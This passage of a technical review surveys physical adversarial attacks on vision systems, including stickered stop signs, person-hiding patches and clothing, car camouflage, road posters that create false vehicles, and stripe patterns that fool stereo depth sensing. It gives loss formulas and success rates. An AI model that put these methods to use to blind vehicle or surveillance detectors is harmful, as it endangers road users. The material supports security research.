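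The limits were clearer in tests with real people, where patches of both designs failed under most rotations and shifts of position. The team also tested the patches physically against detectors not used in the optimisation, and described the results as not good enough to report.

### When the chosen transformations are wrong

EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work under transformations outside the chosen set. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their decal only for views within 8° of vertical. Against SegFormer-B0 in simulation, it succeeded on 28.9% of vehicles seen from within 10° of vertical, 4% at 40° to 50°, and none of the 80 seen from beyond 60°. Part of this decline is unavoidable because a flat decal looks narrower from the side. In nearly overhead views, success also fell with altitude, from 69.1% below 30 metres to 3.6% above 50 metres.

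Adding more transformations to the optimisation can weaken an attack. Woo and Lee optimised patches for hiding cars from an aerial detector with and without simulated rain, snow, fog and other weather. A roof patch optimised without weather lowered the detector's objectness scores by 72.6% on average, compared with 53.8% for one optimised with weather. The patch optimised with weather remained weaker even when the test images contained weather, lowering scores by 54.4% compared with 64.1%.

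Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather during training was unnecessary and may have weakened the patches. But their other measure, mean average precision, which reflects whether the detector still finds the cars, was lower for the weather-trained version of every patch they tested. For the roof patch on clear images, it was 4.1% with weather training, 6.0% without it and 56.2% with no patch. Weather training may therefore have made the patches worse at lowering confidence scores but better at preventing correct detections.

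The simulation failed more clearly at predicting where the patch would work best. On image files, strips laid on the ground around the car lowered objectness by 85.5%, while a roof patch lowered it by 72.6%. Woo and Lee then printed both kinds and filmed a side street from about 40 metres up. With the roof patch, the detector's average objectness score fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, depending on light and motion. With the strips, it fell only to 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the roof patch being consistently visible from above.

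## Printed patches and stickers

Kurakin and colleagues slightly changed every pixel of a picture. In most physical attacks since then, the attacker makes a large change to only a small part of the scene, by printing a strongly coloured pattern and fixing it to an object or laying it nearby.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, gave several reasons why faint, whole-image perturbations are hard to use on physical objects. Such a perturbation also covers the background, but an attacker who can reach a road sign cannot alter the trees and sky behind it, and that background changes as the camera moves. Cameras also miss very faint changes, and printers reproduce colours inexactly.

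In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made a face-recognition network misidentify all 20 people they tried by changing the pixels of each face in digital photos by 1.7 levels on average. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as much.

A stronger pattern is harder to hide. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, note that a pattern usually has to be visible for a camera to capture it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, argued that attackers may not need to hide the pattern, because many models run without anyone checking their inputs and a person who notices a patch may take it for art.

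### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues confined the perturbation to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, about 6.5% of the pixels in a cropped photo of a face. They pursued two goals. In dodging, the network takes the wearer for anyone else, and in impersonation it takes the wearer for a chosen person. For impersonation they solved:

minimise over r: Σₓ loss(f(x + r), target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

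The perturbation r changes only the frames. The sum runs over a set of photos x of the wearer, so that one design works across small changes in pose. The last two terms are the smoothness and printability penalties, with weights κ₁ and κ₂. For dodging, the first term becomes the negative of the loss for the wearer's own identity, so minimising it makes correct identification less likely. Because glasses slip, the program shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to 4° at each step.

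Three of the authors wore the printed frames in a room without outside windows, keeping a fixed distance from the camera and a neutral expression. They had trained two networks to recognise them, one among 10 people and the other among 143. Each percentage below comes from a single session of 30 to 50 photos.

| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|---|
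| First | 10 | 100% | 87.9% |
| Second | 10 | 97.2% | 88.0% |
| Third | 10 | 80.0% | 16.1% |
| First | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 143 | 100% | 16.2% |
| Third | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The third wearer never dodged recognition by the 10-person network in the standard frames, so he needed larger ones that covered 10% of the image. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photos, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

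Impersonation succeeded in every trial against both networks when the frames were added to image files. With printed frames, success depended on who was impersonating whom, and six pairings are too few to show how often it would work in general. Requiring matches to exceed a confidence threshold cut the first wearer's success rate from 87.9% to 48.5% and both of the 16% rates to zero.

### A patch for any scene

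Each pair of frames suited one wearer. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work in any picture, whatever else was in it:

maximise over p: E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the target class, and A pastes the patch p into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing. This extends EOT by also averaging over many unrelated images, so the patch cannot depend on any particular background.

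Brown and colleagues believe that the patch exploits the way classifiers learn. A training photo may show several things but has only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item. The patch contains features of the target class that are stronger than those of any real object. Patches aimed at the class "toaster" worked far better than a picture of a real toaster in digital tests on five ImageNet classifiers, which used 400 random images for each patch size.

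In the team's physical demonstration, one classifier correctly labelled a photo of a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When the team put a printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They gave no success rate for printed patches. On an image-recognition app from another developer, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

If such a patch works because it is prominent, it should have little effect on a detector, which reports each object separately. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to find a toaster where the patch was and to process the rest of the picture normally.

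### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues made the stop signs that Lu and colleagues later tried on two detectors. They used a mask M to keep the perturbation δ on the sign:

minimise over δ: λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*) ]

The mask is 1 where a sticker goes and 0 elsewhere, and y* is the target class. The images xᵢ include real photos of the sign from different distances and angles and also synthetic variations, because the team thought simulation alone would miss some physical effects. Tᵢ moves the pattern to match the sign's position in each image. To choose where to put the stickers, the team first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then solved the problem again with the mask over those areas.

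In "Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" (2018), Eykholt et al. put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". They had trained the classifier on 17 types of US sign. They photographed the stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. The attack worked from all 15, although the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was only 37% to 79%. A second design, made to look like graffiti, worked from 10 of the positions. When they filmed the first design from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier gave the target label in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

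The team had cropped each picture by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the attack produced the target label 70% of the time on average. On a second classifier, the rate fell from 80% to 60%.

### Many boxes for one object

A detector has to locate the sign itself, and it makes many predictions at once. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes this process in YOLO v2, a widely used detector at the time. The network divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. Each box has a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector discards boxes with low scores. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring one and removes those that overlap it heavily.

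Suppose three overlapping boxes around a stop sign score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the detector discards anything below 0.25. Non-maximum suppression keeps only the first box. If an attack lowers that box's score to 0.1, the detector discards it, and the box scoring 0.8 takes its place. To hide the sign, the attacker has to push all three scores below 0.25. As the camera moves, the sign also shifts into other grid cells, where the same pattern has to work again. An attacker who wants the detector to detect a sign that is not there needs only one box above 0.25.

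The loss therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

| Goal | What has to happen | What the attack minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Every box on the object falls below the threshold | The highest score that any box gives it |
| Change its class | The boxes on the object favour the target class | The average loss for the target class over all candidate boxes |
| Create a false object | At least one box rises above the threshold where there is no object | The detector's own training loss, computed with a false label |

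### Hiding signs and people

For a stop sign, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* gives the first of these losses as:

J = max over cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, "stop sign")

Each optimisation step lowers the score of whichever box currently scores highest. Stickers made this way caused YOLO v2 to miss a real stop sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A printed poster covering the whole sign did about as well indoors and somewhat better outdoors, at 72.5%.

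People are harder to hide than signs because they differ in build, clothing and pose, and there is no fixed place on them for a patch. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a board about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. They pasted the pattern onto photos of many different people and minimised:

L = α · NPS + β · TV + L_obj

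They tried three versions of the last term: the detector's objectness score, its score for the class "person", and the product of the two. The table shows the share of people that YOLO v2 still found.

| Patch | People still found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Minimises the class score | 77.6% |
| Minimises the product | 39.3% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.5% |

Lowering the class score tends to make the detector label the person as something else instead of removing the box. One patch, trained to lower the product of the class score and objectness, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering objectness alone avoids this.

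These figures come from patches pasted into image files. The first row is 100% by construction because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own results on the unaltered photos as the correct answers. They tested the printed board only on video and didn't count successes, but found that it worked well if the person held it in the right place.

### Changing the class

Chen and colleagues used the second kind of loss for their stop signs:

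minimise over x′: E[ (1/m) · Σᵢ loss(box i, target) ] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

The sum runs over the m boxes that the detector proposes, and c limits how far the altered sign x′ may depart from the original x. Besides the sign designed to be labeled "person", another was designed to be labeled "sports ball", and the detector gave it that label in 40% of the indoor test positions.

The team also drove slowly towards the signs in a parking lot, with an unaltered stop sign alongside as a control. The detector found the control in every frame. It labelled the first altered sign a person in 190 of 405 frames and a stop sign in one, and found nothing there in the other 214. It labelled the second a sports ball in 161 of 445 frames and found nothing in the other 284. A car that relied on this detector would have missed the stop sign with either kind of error. The attacks were designed to change the sign's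 class, but from a moving car they more often hid the sign from the detector.

The percentages from these experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because newer networks have replaced the ones tested and most of the tests involved only a handful of objects. The methods have lasted better. For example, the loss that Woo and Lee used in 2026 to hide cars from an aerial detector has the same three terms as the one for the person-hiding board.

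### Creating a vehicle that is not there

The recent work on false objects concerns 3D detection, in which a car estimates from its camera images where the objects around it are, in metres. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2026), designed posters that lie flat on the road and make such a detector report a vehicle. A false vehicle could cause a car to brake suddenly, and the attacker needs no access to any real one. They call the method AdvRoad. Its attack loss is:

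J(F(R(x, G(n), t)), y*)

R draws the poster onto the road in image x at position t, with the correct perspective. F is the detector, and J is its training loss. The false label y* marks a vehicle at the poster's position. The team also masks out the real vehicles in the image and deletes their labels so that their share of the loss doesn't dilute the gradient.

The poster comes from a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers n into a picture. The team trained it both to lower the attack loss and to fool a second network that compares its posters with more than 2,000 drone photos of road surfaces. The resulting posters look like worn asphalt. The program then adjusts n for each scene to strengthen the attack.

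Wang and colleagues pasted AdvRoad posters, each two metres by four, into street images at 2,000 positions, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They counted a success when the detector reported an object within two metres of the poster's centre. The success rate ranged from 37.3% to 62.6% across six detectors, compared with at most 1.5% without a poster. A flat photograph of a real vehicle succeeded in 6.3% to 45.1% of cases. On one detector, the photograph came within four percentage points of the AdvRoad posters, so even an ordinary picture of a car easily misleads some of these detectors.

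The best result, a 62.6% success rate, also depended on adjusting the poster to each scene. Without that adjustment, posters succeeded 23.4% of the time on the same detector. An attacker could tailor a poster to a stretch of road they had photographed, but could not change it after printing. An earlier, brightly patterned poster from the same group, which did not imitate a road, reached 91% on this detector. After detectors were briefly retrained on examples of each attack, the bright poster almost never worked, but the AdvRoad posters still succeeded about 20% of the time.

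For the physical test, the team trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster on banner fabric. The detector reported a false vehicle in 170 of 344 frames in sunlight (49%), 78 of 276 in shade (28%) and 57 of 292 indoors (20%). Wrinkling the poster or covering part of it reduced the success rate less than shade did, to 40% and 44% respectively. The tests ended at the detector's output, so they do not show whether a car would have braked.

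### How success changes with the viewpoint

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) asked how far the success of a fixed patch depends on the camera's position. They photographed an object from many sides, built a 3D model of the scene from the photos and attached the patch to the object's surface in the model. They could then render the scene from any viewpoint. To check the method, they printed patches designed to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They did this for seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 photos of each.

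The table compares success in the real photos with two predictions, one from AdvScene and one from the usual shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into the image.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Real photos | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
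| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All photos | All angles | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

In real photos taken close to the object, the success rate fell from 62.6% head-on to almost zero at steep angles. At one to three metres, however, steep angles gave the highest rate of all. There were only seven objects, so one or two may account for most of the photos at a given distance and angle, which could explain the reversal.

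Yuan and Zhang call AdvScene 99.3% consistent with the real photos, but that figure compares only overall averages, where errors in different rows cancel out. The pasted patch scores 93.5% on the same measure, even though it predicts 59.9% success in the row where the real patch almost never worked. AdvScene is much more accurate at close range but overestimates success beyond three metres. It also leaves out weather, changing light and motion blur.

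Yuan and Zhang then used the method on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs, with 2,457 rendered views of each. They optimised each patch from one viewpoint, and its success rate usually dropped as the camera moved away from that viewpoint. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and steep angles. EOT considerably widened the range of successful views, mainly through its changes of perspective, rotation and scale, while the printability and smoothness terms made little difference. The range also varied between the two detectors, even in the same scene.

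A single success rate is therefore an average over the viewpoints that the experimenters chose. With Yuan and Zhang's printed patches, a test using only head-on photos would have given a success rate of more than 60% at distances of up to three metres and about 25% beyond that. In the stop-sign tests, ten of the 15 positions that Eykholt and colleagues used, and that Chen and colleagues adopted, were within 15 feet of the sign, which a car at 30 miles per hour covers in about a third of a second. The stickers also worked from 40 feet, but only one of the 15 photos was taken from that distance.

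## Clothing, vehicle surfaces and other three-dimensional objects

Unlike a flat patch on a board or road sign, a patch on a shirt creases, curves around the body and partly disappears when the wearer turns. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem, because the camera captures only a segment of the pattern. They measured it in digital images, using the person-hiding patch that Thys and colleagues designed. The whole patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 1.000 to 0.352. When they tiled the patch and cut out pieces at random positions, average precision was 0.827, compared with 0.963 for a texture of random colours. Most of the effect depends on the camera seeing one complete copy, so covering a shirt with copies does little to solve the problem.

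Attacks on three-dimensional objects optimise the pattern using a model of how the surface bends and turns, and which parts of it are hidden from view. The model is never exact, and its errors add to the losses from printing and photography.

### Creasing cloth

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured how a shirt deforms. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people moving in it and located the corners of the squares in each frame. A thin-plate spline, a standard formula for bending a flat sheet, then gave the shift of every other point p = (x, y):

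Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σᵢ cᵢ · U(‖p − pᵢ‖), with U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms move, stretch and slant the whole sheet, and the sum adds bending around the corners pᵢ. The program solves a set of linear equations to find the coefficients that map each corner from its position in one frame to its position in another, once for horizontal shifts and once for vertical ones.

The optimisation changes only the printed pattern. It averages over the measured deformations and the usual changes in scale, rotation, brightness and blur. Xu and colleagues tested the pattern on 10 digitally edited videos and on 24 videos of people wearing printed shirts. They also retrained Thys and colleagues' patch on their own footage. The table gives the share of video frames in which each attack worked.

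| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |
| Without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |

The cloth model raised attack success considerably, both digitally and on printed shirts. With or without it, though, the printed shirts lost about a quarter of their digital success, probably because of factors the spline does not describe, such as ink, camera and new surroundings.

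A spline also cannot restore cloth hidden from the camera. The shirt worked in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place but in only 32% when he sat, which hid part of the pattern. It worked well at angles up to about 20° from head-on and at distances up to about 4 metres, but success dropped sharply at 30°.

### Textures without a centre

Hu, Huang and colleagues designed a texture in which any patch-sized piece should fool the detector. They first trained a generator made only of convolutions, which treat every position in the same way. A generator of this kind that can produce one effective patch can also produce a cloth of any size, with every patch-sized piece coming from the same process. They then froze the generator and optimised a small block of its input whose left edge continues into its right and whose top continues into its bottom. Repeating this block as input gives a seamless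 texture of any size.

A tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the success rate against YOLOv2 was 89% for the dress, 77% for the T-shirt and 29% for the skirt, compared with 9% for random colours. The T-shirt almost always hid its wearer from the detector when seen from the front or back, but worked less well from the side, where less of the cloth is visible.

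### Bodies that change pose

A repeating texture needs no model of the body, but its bright, repeated pattern is easy to notice. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, imitated ordinary camouflage. They optimised the pattern on a mesh (a surface made of small triangles) of a person wearing a T-shirt and trousers. Each colour has a set of control points, and a pixel tends to take the colour of the nearest point. The optimisation moves the points and adjusts how each pixel's colour is selected from a fixed palette.

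The program uses two flat maps of each garment to simulate shifting cloth. The first preserves distances, so that a tailor can cut and sew the printed pieces. The second keeps neighbouring points on the garment next to each other. The program warps the second map and looks up the colours in the first, because warping the first directly can put colours from the back of a shirt on its front. The team printed and sewed the clothes, which evaded three detectors from several angles.

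The mesh was in one basic pose. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) rebuilt this camouflage attack on its own body model to test the effect of changing the pose. Against Fast R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time in a fixed pose but only 25.5% across varied poses.

Their own attack uses a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and density of every point in space. Adding these up along each camera ray produces a picture. A dynamic version also takes the body's pose as an input, so it can show the person in positions that nobody filmed. Since the clothing's colours are buried in the network's parameters, Li and colleagues chose a version that outputs, for each pixel, a body part and a position on that part's texture. Changing the clothes then only means looking up a different texture. They solve:

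minimise over z: E[ confidence(x(z, pose, camera, light, background)) ]

Here x is the rendered picture, and the confidence is that of the detected box that best overlaps the person. The starting noise, z, is what Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, turns into the pattern. The generator, the body model and the detector stay fixed. Each step samples new poses, lighting and backgrounds, with cameras all around the person and up to 30° above.

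On 1,000 unseen poses, the digital attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. Li and colleagues then made long-sleeved tops and trousers. In one physical test, these hid the wearer from Fast R-CNN in 82% of frames. In another, at 1 to 5 metres in three rooms and at three times of day outdoors, success ranged from 92% to 98%. The clothes in the second test worked about as well as the digital attack, but that test was at short range and used the detector the clothes were designed to fool. Success also depended heavily on how much of the body the pattern covered. In digital tests against that detector, a pattern on the upper body alone succeeded 23.3% of the time, compared with 84.4% when it also covered the arms and thighs.

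Success rates for clothing depend heavily on how closely a detected box must match the true box around the person. Usually, the overlap between the two boxes must be at least half of the area they cover together, so a detector that finds the person but draws a poor box counts as fooled. When Li and colleagues lowered the requirement to 1%, the repeating texture's success in their tests fell from 17.9% to 1.5%, while their own attack still reached 85.7%.

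*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the body as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. The team kept the geometry fixed and optimised both a set of camouflage tiles and the choice of tile for each part of the garment. The design averaged 86.2% success across several detectors in digital tests. The team also made it into clothing and tested it at different distances and angles.

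### Car bodies and altered shapes

A car is rigid, unlike clothing, but its panels face in every direction. Attackers therefore render a mesh of the car from many viewpoints and optimise only the texture of its painted surface, leaving its shape, windows and wheels unchanged. Early methods searched for a texture by trial and error in a simulator. Later ones used differentiable rendering, or trained a network to imitate a photorealistic renderer, so that the gradients could account for lighting and shadows. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, noted that such camouflage had been tested only in simulators or on toy cars.

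An attacker can also change an object's shape. A shape attack moves the corners of the mesh and can leave the colours alone, so the renderer has to supply gradients for positions as well. MeshAdv, an early shape attack, used such a renderer to make adversarial meshes. The 3D-printed turtle instead had an adversarial texture on an ordinary shape. Wei and colleagues list two attacks from 2020 and 2021 that use 3D-printed objects. Both target LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and so depends more on an object's shape than its colour.

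### A full-size car in adversarial camouflage

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with an adversarial texture. They had optimised the texture for a different car and against YOLOv3, an older detector. To fit it to the Peugeot, they matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars, rescaled each part and blended the seams. They then used an image-enlarging network to take the design from 1:24 scale to full size.

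The team took 394 photos of the car before and after wrapping, about a week apart. The car faced north, south, east and west in turn, and the photographers walked around it at a close and a far distance. They also took photos from a rooftop about two storeys up. The team compared miss rates, the share of cars that a detector fails to find, with those from earlier simulations and model-car tests. Each cell gives the miss rate without camouflage, then with it.

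| Detector | Simulation | 1:24 model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

On the real car, camouflage raised miss rates by 2.5 to 13.1 percentage points, compared with 31 to 50 points in simulation. Di and colleagues also tested three other detectors on the real car. After the car was wrapped, YOLO11's miss rate rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but SSD's and Faster R-CNN's fell slightly. If about half of the photos show the wrapped car, RT-DETR's 2.5% is about five photos.

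The three settings also differed in how hard plain cars were to detect. YOLOv5 missed 28.8% of them in simulation but only 3.9% in the real photos, so the real photos included fewer borderline cases in which camouflage could easily cause a miss. There was no comparison with a car wrapped in an ordinary bold pattern, so it is unclear how much of the remaining effect came from the optimisation and how much from unusual paintwork.

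Di and colleagues took 26 photos of the wrapped car with a small drone. YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and two other detectors a mobile phone. They argue that the camouflage works better from above because the roof fills the view while the wheels and grille are hidden. That is plausible, but they gave only examples, with no miss rates and no comparison with the plain car from above. Detectors trained mostly on ground-level photos may mislabel ordinary cars from that angle too.

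### Patches filmed from above

Du and colleagues put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone, 60 metres above a car park. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and each of the three strips around a car was 3.2 metres long. The detector was a YOLOv3 model retrained on overhead images of cars. The side-street videos contained 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without, and the car-park videos contained 1,084 with and 1,042 without.

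Woo and Lee's 2026 study reuses the outdoor results of Du and colleagues, with the same frame counts and scores. Only the digital tests are new, and their results roughly match those of the original digital tests.

The table shows how much Du and colleagues' attacks reduced the detector's objectness score in digital and physical tests. The blue car was parked in shade and the others in sunlight.

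| Patch and site | Image files | Random pattern, image files | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street, 40 m | 71.2% | 29.0% | Grey car 74.9%, white car 71.5% |
| Strips, side street, 40 m | 81.4% | 22.0% | Grey car 57.1%, white car 25.2% |
| Roof, car park, 60 m | 87.8% | 51.3% | Grey car 49.1%, white car 25.4%, blue car 79.2% |

The roof patches on the side street lost no effectiveness when printed. The strips lost much more, and the amount depended on the car. Woo and Lee suggest that strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so small errors in placement or viewpoint misalign them, while a roof patch moves with the car. Neither team tested this by varying the placement outdoors.

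In the car-park image files, a random pattern lowered the score by 51.3%, more than the optimised patch did on the real grey or white car. Du and colleagues printed only optimised patches, so the benefit of optimisation outdoors remains unknown.

### Separating the causes

Colour has received the least direct testing. Xu and colleagues printed 960 colour samples on a T-shirt and fitted a formula that predicts the printed colour from the digital one. Di and colleagues checked their colours only after finishing the design. Neither team printed the same pattern with and without a correction, so nobody knows how much of the gap on these objects is due to colour. The aerial decal study isolated the choice of colours, but only in simulation and with mixed results.

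The loss of resolution with distance has a clearer effect. Hu, Huang and colleagues filmed their T-shirt at seven distances, with 192 frames at each, and the attack's success rate fell from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres. Woo and Lee's digital tests also suggest that fine detail contributes little in images taken from high above. Strips optimised without a smoothness penalty lowered the objectness score by 33.2%, while those optimised with a moderate penalty lowered it by 80.8%.

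YOLOv3 detects small, medium and large objects with separate parts of its network, so a person's distance from the camera affects which part detects them. Hu, Huang and colleagues had trained one texture mainly against the part for medium-sized objects. People in the test videos appeared too large for that part, so the researchers halved the size of the frames before testing. An attack can therefore fail when the wearer is too close, as well as when they are too far away.

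Lighting made less difference in most comparisons. On the side street, the roof patch lowered the parked grey car's score by 74.9% in sun and 74.5% in shade. It lowered the white car's score by 71.5% in sun and 80.3% in shade. Against YOLOv2, the repeating-texture T-shirt succeeded 77.1% of the time indoors and 71.4% outdoors, while the version designed for Faster R-CNN did slightly better outdoors. The success rate of Xu and colleagues' shirt fell more, from 64% indoors to 47% outdoors, although the locations differed in more than lighting.

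Di and colleagues' 200 evening photos cannot isolate the effect of dim light on camouflage, because none of them show the car unwrapped. They concluded that dim light weakens camouflage, since YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car in only 7.6% of the photos. But the evening photos were probably easier, since SSD missed the wrapped car in none of them even though it had missed 14.1% of the unwrapped cars by day.

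Model mismatch can greatly weaken an attack, as the fall from 97.2% to 25.5% between fixed and varied poses shows. The full-size test had two mismatches, because the camouflage was designed for a different car and a different detector. The change of detector seems to matter, since the camouflage raised the miss rate by 13.1 points on YOLOv5 but by only 5.8 on the newer YOLOv8 and 3.0 on the still newer YOLO11. It cannot explain the whole gap, because in simulation the camouflage raised miss rates by at least 31 points even on detectors other than YOLOv3. The rest could come from the change of car, the enlargement, the printing or the easier photos. Rendering the Peugeot with the transferred texture before printing the film would have shown how much the change of car weakened the attack, but Di and colleagues report no such test.

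## Attacks on depth sensing, LiDAR and the camera lens

Most of the attacks described so far work by changing the colours a camera records. Vehicles and robots also have to measure distance, and many use a pair of cameras or LiDAR to do it. A pair of cameras can measure the distance to a point reliably only if that point in one picture has a single match in the other, and LiDAR can do so only if each laser pulse comes straight back from the first thing it hits. Some objects break these conditions, and others exploit weaknesses in the neural network that interprets the measurements.

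### Repeated stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera consists of two cameras a fixed distance apart, called the baseline. Each point in the scene appears at a slightly different position in the two images. The shift between these positions, the disparity, shrinks as the point gets further away. Software matches each point in one image to the same point in the other and then calculates its distance by triangulation. For two parallel cameras:

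distance = f · B / d

Here B is the baseline, and d and f are the disparity and focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.5 metres, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels. If the match is off by one pixel, at 49, the calculated distance is 10.2 metres. At 50 metres the disparity is 10 pixels, and a match at 9 gives 55.6 metres. This is why the accuracy of stereo cameras falls with distance, as *Sensors for Mobile Robots* (2022) notes.

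To match a pixel x, the software compares it with candidates along a line in the other image and picks the disparity with the lowest matching cost C. *DepthVanish* (2025) gives the condition that makes this choice ambiguous. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, the cost is almost the same at regular steps:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s), for any whole number n

Matching also fails on a blank wall. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) explains that all candidates on a blank surface match equally poorly, whereas a repeated pattern produces several good matches, all but one of them false.

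The geometry shows how large the errors can be. Suppose the pattern repeats every P metres on a flat surface that faces the cameras at distance Z. A match that is off by n repeats then gives:

false distance = Z · B / (B + n·P)

With the camera described above and stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres, a surface 10 metres away can appear to be 8.3 metres away (n = 1) or 12.5 metres away (n = −1). The ratio of false to true distance is the same at every distance Z, so moving closer would not by itself correct the error.

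In September 2026, Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities reported that this weakness is widespread, having found it in several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and learned models (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The announcement omits the names of these systems and the size of the distance errors. The team was due to present the full study in November at ACM CCS, a cybersecurity conference.

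In one driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

The Florida team also found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but repetition alone does not guarantee this. In an example from *DepthVanish*, the software estimated the distance to a plain repeated patch 7 metres away as 7.1 metres. This is probably because the edges of a small patch do not repeat, so they have only one good match, which helps the software match the rest correctly. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated textures made the patches much more effective, including against a commercial depth camera.

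An attacker can also cover a whole vehicle with an adversarial texture. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) optimised such a texture to give the vehicle the same apparent depth as its background, so that it would not stand out as an obstacle. They rendered the texture separately for each of the two cameras because the cameras see the vehicle from slightly different positions.

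### Shapes and mirrors that mislead LiDAR

LiDAR scans its surroundings with laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. Chi, Msahli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, describe the result as a 3D map in which each object has its own cloud of points. From this cloud, the driving software can work out the object's distance, size, speed and shape.

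Stickers barely affect the points a LiDAR records, so Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the object's shape. They took a digital mesh of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of its triangles until the detector no longer reported an obstacle. The finished cone looks slightly worn or broken.

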